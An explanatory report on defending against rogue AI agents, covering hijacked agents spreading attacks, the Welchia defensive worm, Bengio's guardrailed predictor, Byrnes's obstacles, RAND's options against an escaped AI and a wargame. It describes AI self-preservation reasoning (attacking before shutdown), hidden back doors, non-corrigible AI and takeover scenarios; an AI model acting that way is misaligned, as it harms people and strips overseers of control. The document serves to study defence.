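Using several models helps, but less than it would if they failed independently. Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they worked 44% to 81% of the time. Suppose an attack has a 0.5% chance of fooling one model and a 5% chance of fooling another. If the two failed independently, it would fool both 0.025% of the time. If 44% of the attacks that beat the stronger model also beat the weaker one, it would fool both 0.22% of the time, about nine times as often. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and contestants may have reused tricks between models. Attacks that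 had beaten the weaker Qwen3 model almost never worked on Opus 4.5, so a second model adds protection if it is hard to fool.

A hijacked agent can hijack others through the messages it sends them. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects that if all the agents ran on the same easily hijacked model and each was in contact with five others, an attack could reach nearly all of them in about five rounds of messages.

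A defending agent built on the same model as the rogue agent may also share any flaws that came from that model's training. If OpenAI's defences had depended on the model family it shut down in July, the company would have had to switch them off too or rely on a model it no longer trusted. Defenders can reduce this risk by using a model from another developer and by keeping fixed rules and decoys that don't need a model.

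### Welchia, a worm released to remove a worm

The Blaster worm began spreading on 11 August 2003 through a flaw in Windows. A week later somebody released Welchia, which got in through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch for the flaw, and restarted the computer. It was a simple program that could not detect its effect on a network as a whole.

Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* reported that when many computers on one network downloaded the patch at the same time, the traffic could bring the network down. For example, 50,000 machines that each fetched a one-megabyte file over a shared 100-megabit connection would fill it for more than an hour. David Perry of the security company Trend Micro told Time that "virus writers don't do quality assurance".

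Welchia badly disrupted a US Navy network that had escaped Blaster. The Navy had updated its antivirus software to recognise Blaster, but that did not stop Welchia. It was also about to install Microsoft's patch after weeks of testing. Welchia infected thousands of machines and nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). On the Monday night, Symantec released an antivirus update that recognised Welchia, and staff had contained the worm by Wednesday morning. Air Canada was also hit, according to OODA Loop.

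In September, Welchia, a worm meant to protect computers, got into the State Department's network in Washington. In response, staff disconnected the system that checks visa applicants against records of suspected terrorists and other criminals, and it was unavailable for nine hours. A spokeswoman said that the worm had never infected that system and that the interruption was solely a security precaution (IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*).

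After reading that about three-quarters of the Navy network was unusable, Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the Welchia case the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. An AI agent might avoid some of Welchia's mistakes, for example by watching the traffic and spreading the downloads over several days. But it would still change computers without the consent of their owners, who might have good reasons to wait. The Navy, for example, was testing the patch because earlier ones had caused problems.

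### When two automatic systems react to each other

In 2004 the makers of the Netsky and Bagle worms used them to fight each other. Some versions of Netsky removed Bagle, and both sides kept releasing new versions, reaching about 28 of Bagle and 29 of Netsky by June. People wrote each version, which limited the pace, but two automatic defences could react to each other within seconds.

Suppose two companies exchange data, and each has an agent that blocks suspicious machines. When company A blocks one of B's machines, the machine keeps trying to reconnect, which looks like an attack. B's agent detects the failed connections and blocks some of A's machines in return. If A blocks *a* machines for each one B blocks, and B blocks *b* machines for each one A blocks, every full round multiplies the number of new blocks by *ab*. The exchange grows if *ab* is more than 1 and dies out if it is less.

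If a and b are both 1.5, one blocked machine becomes 58 after five rounds, which takes less than two minutes at 20 seconds a round. If both are 0.8, the exchange soon fades. The companies can't easily know which case they are in, because each controls only its own agent. A third party could also start the exchange on purpose by sending A hostile traffic that seems to come from B.

A limit on how many machines an agent may block in an hour would stop the blocking from growing, and so would a short pause like the one in futures trading during the 2010 flash crash. The companies would lose some connections until someone fixed the problem. The damage would be much worse if the agents attacked each other's machines, because each attack would be real evidence of hostility.

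### Computers that belong to someone else

The law in most places forbids that kind of counter-attack. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 both make it a crime to enter someone else's computer without authorisation, with no exception for a victim pursuing an intruder. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its more than 70 member countries to outlaw unauthorised access. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 would have let victims go outside their own networks, within limits, to identify attackers, but it did not pass.

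The ban protects bystanders, because intruders often work through computers they have already taken over. A company that struck back at the machine attacking it might disable a hospital's server. A human investigator can make that mistake too, but an agent could repeat it on hundreds of machines before anyone objected.

Governments can authorise actions that private defenders may not take. In 2021 a US court allowed the FBI to remove malicious programs from hundreds of hacked email servers without asking the owners first. Unlike Welchia, the FBI had legal permission and removed only programs it had identified beforehand. It didn't install patches, which might have broken something. Owners can also agree in advance, as customers do when they let a security company isolate their computers. These arrangements cover much of what a defensive agent needs to do, but they don't cover pursuing a rogue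 agent across many countries, as would the hunter-killer AI that the research organisation RAND has considered.

### What refusing autonomy costs

Refusing to use defensive agents is also risky. A Navy captain told Route Fifty that caution usually rewards you but "sometimes it penalizes you", and that he would have installed the patch sooner if he had known how fast the Welchia worm would spread.

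In missile defence, waiting for a human decision can get people killed. In 2003, Patriot batteries killed three airmen by mistake, but they also apparently shot down nine missiles. If waiting for a human decision would have let all nine through, automatic fire saved more lives than it took as long as those missiles would have killed more than three people in total. In 1991, a single Scud that Patriot failed to stop killed 28 American soldiers. The comparison is crude, since human operators might have stopped some of the nine in time.

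For a company, the choice depends on how much power it gives the agent. Suppose a company has 2,000 laptops and receives 1,000 alerts a year at night, when no analyst is on duty. About 6% of the alerts are real attacks, close to the 5.8% that The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) gives for AI-related security alerts. Each successful attack costs $50,000, and wrongly isolating a laptop costs $100. Apart from the 5.8%, these figures and the others in the table are invented.

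| Policy at night | Attacks that succeed | Harmless alerts acted on | Yearly cost without hijacking | Loss if an attacker turns the defence against the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an analyst | 60 | 0 | $3 million | None |
| A rule isolates the laptop after every alert | 30 | 940 | $1.59 million | $200,000 |
| An agent investigates and can only isolate laptops | 24 | 94 | $1.21 million | $200,000 |
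| An agent investigates and has administrator rights | 15 | 94 | $0.76 million | $50 million |

Waiting is the most expensive policy by far. The agent that can only isolate laptops would be worth having even if someone hijacked it once a year, because at worst it could isolate all 2,000 laptops for a day. Administrator rights save another $450,000 a year but add $49.8 million to the loss from a hijacking, so they pay off only if the chance of a hijacking is below about 0.9% a year. If real attacks were ten times rarer, that chance would have to be below about 0.09%.

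Nobody has measured that chance for a working defensive agent. The nearest figure is the 2.0% chance of beating Opus 5 within 15 attempts. That may be too high, because tricking an agent into one harmful action is easier than using it to take over a network, but a determined attacker would not stop at 15 attempts. The calculation covers only one company. If thousands of companies used the same agent, one successful attack could cost each of them $50 million in the same week, when help would be hard to get.

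## Would an attacker far more capable than people change the answer?

Bengio and colleagues, who proposed AI without goals, nevertheless wrote in 2025 that a safe agentic superintelligence "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system". A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people. If the attacker were one, people might not foresee even the kinds of attack it would use, so they could not write the right rules or train a narrow agent on the right examples.

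Bengio and his co-authors describe two ways such an attacker could arise. Hostile groups could turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, for instance by running a predictor in a loop, or somebody could use an uncontrolled superintelligence as a geopolitical threat. Regulations and treaties would reduce these risks but not remove them. The Scientist AI would add to the danger if somebody stole it.

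### Could a predictor show whether a safe agent is possible?

Bengio and colleagues do not propose building the defensive agent yet. They would have the Scientist AI help researchers find out whether and how anyone can design a reliably safe superintelligent agent. The researchers would also need to know whether they could get strong evidence of safety at each step before taking the next.

An ordinary AI agent could do this research, but it might deceive its users, for example by proposing code with a hidden back door. Bengio and colleagues expect a predictor to be more trustworthy, partly because its training favours simple theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial weight, so ten bits of hidden instructions would reduce that weight by a factor of 1,024. They add that this threat needs more research.

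The predictor could also help researchers choose experiments by their information gain:

gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result.

Suppose researchers think a method of controlling AI is equally likely to keep working or to fail as AI becomes more capable, which is one bit of uncertainty. A test that the method would pass 90% of the time if it will keep working, and 10% of the time if it will fail, would reduce that uncertainty to 0.47 bits. If the figures were 55% and 45%, 0.99 bits would remain, and the researchers would learn almost nothing.

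The most direct way to learn whether a superintelligent agent is safe is to build one and let it act, but this may be too dangerous, because an unsafe agent could become the attacker that people feared. Tests on weaker agents avoid this danger, but a stronger agent may behave differently. The predictor could estimate how well the results carry over, but it would have no past superintelligence to learn from. The research might therefore produce no confident answer. It might also show that nobody can build a safe agent. In either case, people would have to defend themselves without one.

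### An agent built from an honest predictor

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio described how the predictor could become a safe agent. For each possible action, a program would query the predictor for the probability that the action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The predictor would also give a range around each estimate to show how uncertain it is. If the range were too wide, the system would reject the query.

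Suppose an unfamiliar AI has broken into an electricity company's control network. People have set the maximum acceptable chance of serious harm at 2%, and the agent applies this limit to the top of each range. These figures are invented.

| Action | Chance of removing the intruder | Chance of serious harm | Range for that chance | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one control computer | 55% | 0.4% | 0.2% to 0.6% | Yes |
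| Disconnect the control network and run the grid by hand | 85% | 1% | 0.5% to 1.5% | Yes |
| Release a new program that erases the intruder everywhere | 95% | 1% | 0.1% to 20% | No |

An agent that looked only at the best estimates would release the new program. With the ranges, it disconnects the network instead.

The ranges matter because an agent that searches through many actions will find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action in 10,000, an agent that considers a million dangerous actions will find about 100 that the guardrail approves. Training could then teach the agent to prefer them. Bengio would prevent this by training one neural network both to choose actions and to estimate their harm, so that training never favours actions whose harm the network can't estimate reliably. He calls the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because an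 opponent can always find a way past an imperfect guardrail.

A rogue agent outside the defender's control is such an opponent, and it can influence what the defender's predictor observes. If it behaves in ways nobody has seen before, the ranges will be wide, and the defending agent may reject every action and leave the intruder alone.

Developers could instead have the agent compare each action with doing nothing. If leaving the intruder alone carried a 60% chance of serious harm and releasing the new program carried at most a 20% chance, releasing it would be the better choice. But the agent would then take its riskiest actions when it knew least. An attacker could also provoke a destructive response by making inaction look disastrous.

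Bengio said the mathematics behind the predictor's guarantee could also protect the agent, but the published proof does not yet cover agents. The guarantee would also require developers to train a model from scratch, which costs far more than adapting an existing one.

LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors at the time of the interview and was negotiating with governments for much more. Bengio said that training the agent would take about as much computing power as training the leading models, which LawZero could not afford. LawZero planned to test the method on small models first, and he expected the agent to take "more years than months". If a rogue superintelligence appeared before then, this defence would not yet exist.

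The agent would also need to be roughly as capable as its opponent. Bengio expects his method to produce more capable AI than current training does, because it rewards a model for working out causes, which should help in unfamiliar situations. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this because AI companies would presumably be investing in a method that gave them an advantage. Bengio replied that the companies had not yet seen the mathematics and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Experiments comparing the two training methods on models of the same size would be better evidence than either argument.

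The guarantee would not stop an owner from using the agent to dominate other people, and an agent able to defeat a superintelligence would be very useful for that. Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than loss of control. He would like a coalition of countries to share control of the most advanced systems. Shared control could delay the defence if several governments had to approve a response one after another. They could avoid most of this delay by agreeing beforehand when the agent may act, but they would have to set those conditions without knowing what the attack would look like.

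### Why good AI might still lose

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that even powerful, well-behaved AI would fail to protect people in many situations. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do any intellectual work at least as well as people. Byrnes names four obstacles for defenders.

Attack may be easier than defence. Suppose stopping an attack takes k times the resources needed to launch it. Defenders can then stop every attack only if they have more than k times the attacker's resources. People with 99 times a rogue AI's resources would succeed if k were 50 and fail if it were 200. Copying the attacker, as the strategy-stealing assumption suggests, would not solve this, because launching an attack of their own would not protect anyone. More money may not help either if the defence is slow as well as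 expensive, as a vaccine trial is.

People may also not trust their own AI enough to let it act. Suppose a rogue AI doubles its number of copies every six hours, and officials take two days to check the defending AI's plan. By the time they approve it, there are 256 times (2⁸) as many copies to remove. The officials may still be right to check, since an AI that only pretends to be on their side would ask for the same permission. Bengio's approach is aimed at this lack of trust, because officials with good evidence that an agent was safe could approve its plans sooner.

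Defenders may lack resources. For instance, their AI might have to obey the law and run on computers that someone has paid for, while a rogue AI could steal computing power and money.

Good AI may need to prevent dangerous AI from appearing at all, because a defence that starts afterwards could be too late. If 20 groups each had a 2% chance per year of releasing a rogue AI, the chance that at least one did would be 33% a year. To prevent this, defenders would have to interfere with people who had not yet harmed anyone.

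Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would overcome these obstacles. He considers three extreme measures instead:

- Some group could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI.
- People could rely on a friendly AI that is not corrigible, meaning that it would not let them correct it or switch it off.
- After a catastrophe caused by AGI, people could build a massive system to defend against all AGIs.

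He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these, because a safe and powerful enough AGI would be hard to build, responsible people would be reluctant to use one aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could be disastrous. A friendly AI that was not corrigible would avoid the two-day delay, since it would not need anyone's approval. But if people were wrong about its goals, they could not undo the mistake. Such an AI would be nearly the opposite of Bengio's agent, which a guardrail can always stop.

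One reply is that the first rogue AI may not be so powerful. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an AI that expects its developer to shut it down or delete it may attack while it is still weaker than people, because a small chance of success is better for it than certain defeat. It may also overestimate its chances, or want something less than control of the world. If p is its chance of success now, s the chance that it will still be running later, and q its chance of success later, it does better to attack now when

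p > s × q.

Suppose a rogue AI has a 3% chance of succeeding if it attacks now (p), a 5% chance of surviving if it waits (s), and a 50% chance of succeeding later if it survives (q). Waiting gives it only a 2.5% chance of success, so it attacks now. If s were 20%, waiting would give it a 10% chance, and it would stay hidden. Developers who replace their models often may therefore provoke earlier, weaker attacks, which defenders could stop and learn from. But an AI could improve its chances of surviving by hiding a copy of itself, and defeating a weak rogue AI would not stop a stronger one later.

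Another reply is to protect whatever a rogue AI would attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper arguing that people can design practical safeguards for American infrastructure against a future superintelligence. Defenders would stop the AI when it tried to do harm, instead of trying to keep it confined. If this worked, it would also protect people from a superintelligence that obeyed a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power.

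Hardening can also exploit limits that greater intelligence does not remove. Even a far more intelligent attacker cannot delete a disconnected backup over the internet, though it might persuade an employee to plug the backup in. Defenders could benefit from the backup without foreseeing the attack, as long as they knew which data they couldn't do without.

Seth Herd recommends Byrnes's analysis in a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* but remains pessimistic. He concludes that the only two long-term strategies that are probably viable are preventing AGI from spreading to more people and a benevolent takeover. Preventing the spread would be too late against an attacker that had already escaped, and a takeover would require people to trust whoever took over, or the AI that did it for them.

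### If a rogue AI had spread around the world

The leading AI models already run in several data centres, so a rogue AI could copy itself to any servers it could reach. Stopping it might require shutting down large parts of the internet, according to Vox. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Vox that people propose wild responses without thinking them through.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses the United States could try alone, at short notice and with global effect. It assumes that the rogue AI has spread worldwide, or is about to, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe.

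The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. A metal-clad building without windows would cut this to about 50 volts. Only about 100,000 square kilometres beneath each explosion would receive more than three-quarters of the peak strength. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

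(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The United States would also have to pause between explosions while the atmosphere recovered. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. The pulses could destroy power grids that people need, while the AI survived on shielded machines or restored itself from backups. Vermeer concludes that using them may not be a viable option.

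Shutting down the internet might stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this.

| Method | Main obstacle | How the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that tell networks where to send data | The US would need control of nearly all the largest providers, most of them probably abroad | Find routes through smaller or private networks |
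| Shut down the root servers of the system that turns web names into numerical addresses | Twelve organisations run them, three outside the US | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect cables and the exchanges where networks meet | There are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables | Use satellites and companies' private links |

The root servers may be the easiest target, since nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Other servers keep copies of their information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, people would suffer more than a capable AI, because the domain name system exists mainly to spare people from remembering numerical addresses.

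Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchanges and some important cables would disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in the time available. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to organise its removal from every infected computer without using the internet.

The third option is to release specialised AI. One version, "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. The vermin would have to rewrite themselves as the rogue AI learned to remove them. If they left it a tenth of each machine's power, an hour's work would take it ten hours, but a hospital using the same machine would also slow down. People could include a kill switch to remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

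"Hunter-killer" AI would find and erase the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer thinks it might be impossible to make such a system strong enough to win while keeping it under human control, because guardrails could prevent it from competing with an opponent that had none.

Against this, he points out that the defenders could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take over scattered computers one at a time. For example, if the rogue AI stole 100,000 computers, each with a hundredth of the power of a data-centre chip, it would have the equivalent of 1,000 chips. A defender with 100,000 chips would have 100 times as much computing power. This is a good answer to Byrnes's worry about resources, but not to his worry about trust.

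Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other options, though still highly speculative. He describes both versions as narrow tools with little or no agency, but they would have to track an opponent, change their methods and break into new machines. A program that does this is an agent, even if it has only one task, so someone who objected to defensive agents would have reason to object to these too.

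He also suggests combining the options, for example by releasing specialised AI first and restricting the internet afterwards. The order matters because hunter-killers need the network to reach infected machines. Closing it too early would stop them from reaching copies they had missed, but keeping it open too long would give the rogue AI more time to spread.

Vermeer left out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to a data centre, and responses that countries would need a long time to coordinate. His pessimism therefore applies mainly to one country acting alone at the last minute. He recommends that governments plan joint responses before a crisis, but he emphasizes prevention most because none of the tools he examined looks reliable. His study relies on reasoning and existing technical literature, since nobody can safely test most of these measures.

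### Identifying the attacker

People may not know at first that their attacker is a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025. A total of 50 participants, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior national security advisers.

The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The participants did not know at first who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread worldwide, and were taking over factories.

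The response participants wanted depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Preparing to fight China would conflict with asking for its help.

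They also identified "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. An invented example shows when these are the better choice. Suppose the right targeted response leads to a loss of 10, the wrong one to a loss of 100, and a no-regret response to a loss of 30 in every case. If p is the probability that officials have identified the attacker correctly, the targeted response is better when

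10p + 100(1 − p) < 30, or p > 78%.

A predictor without goals could estimate p, and officials would probably have hours or days to consider the estimate. But a far more capable attacker could forge the evidence. Suppose officials start with a 25% chance that China is responsible and a 75% chance that a rogue AI is. They then find Chinese code, which would appear in 80% of Chinese attacks and 1% of attacks by a rogue AI. The chance that China is responsible rises to 96%. If the rogue AI planted such code in 80% of its attacks, the chance would still be 25%. A predictor that didn't allow for forgery could help start a war between the countries that most needed to cooperate.

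Many participants said that once a rogue AI had spread as far as it did in the exercise, an effective response might be nearly impossible. In every run they wanted to counterattack but were unsure how, and some argued that the country would need its own AI for cyber defence. Smith and colleagues do not say whether those participants meant autonomous agents or tools that advise people.

The exercise can't show which response would work, because RAND's researchers had decided beforehand that the AI would spread. But it does show that officials thought they lacked ways to shut down particular machines, backups for essential services such as food supply and health care, and a channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The government would then need a separate, trusted way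 to communicate before it could order even a no-regret response.
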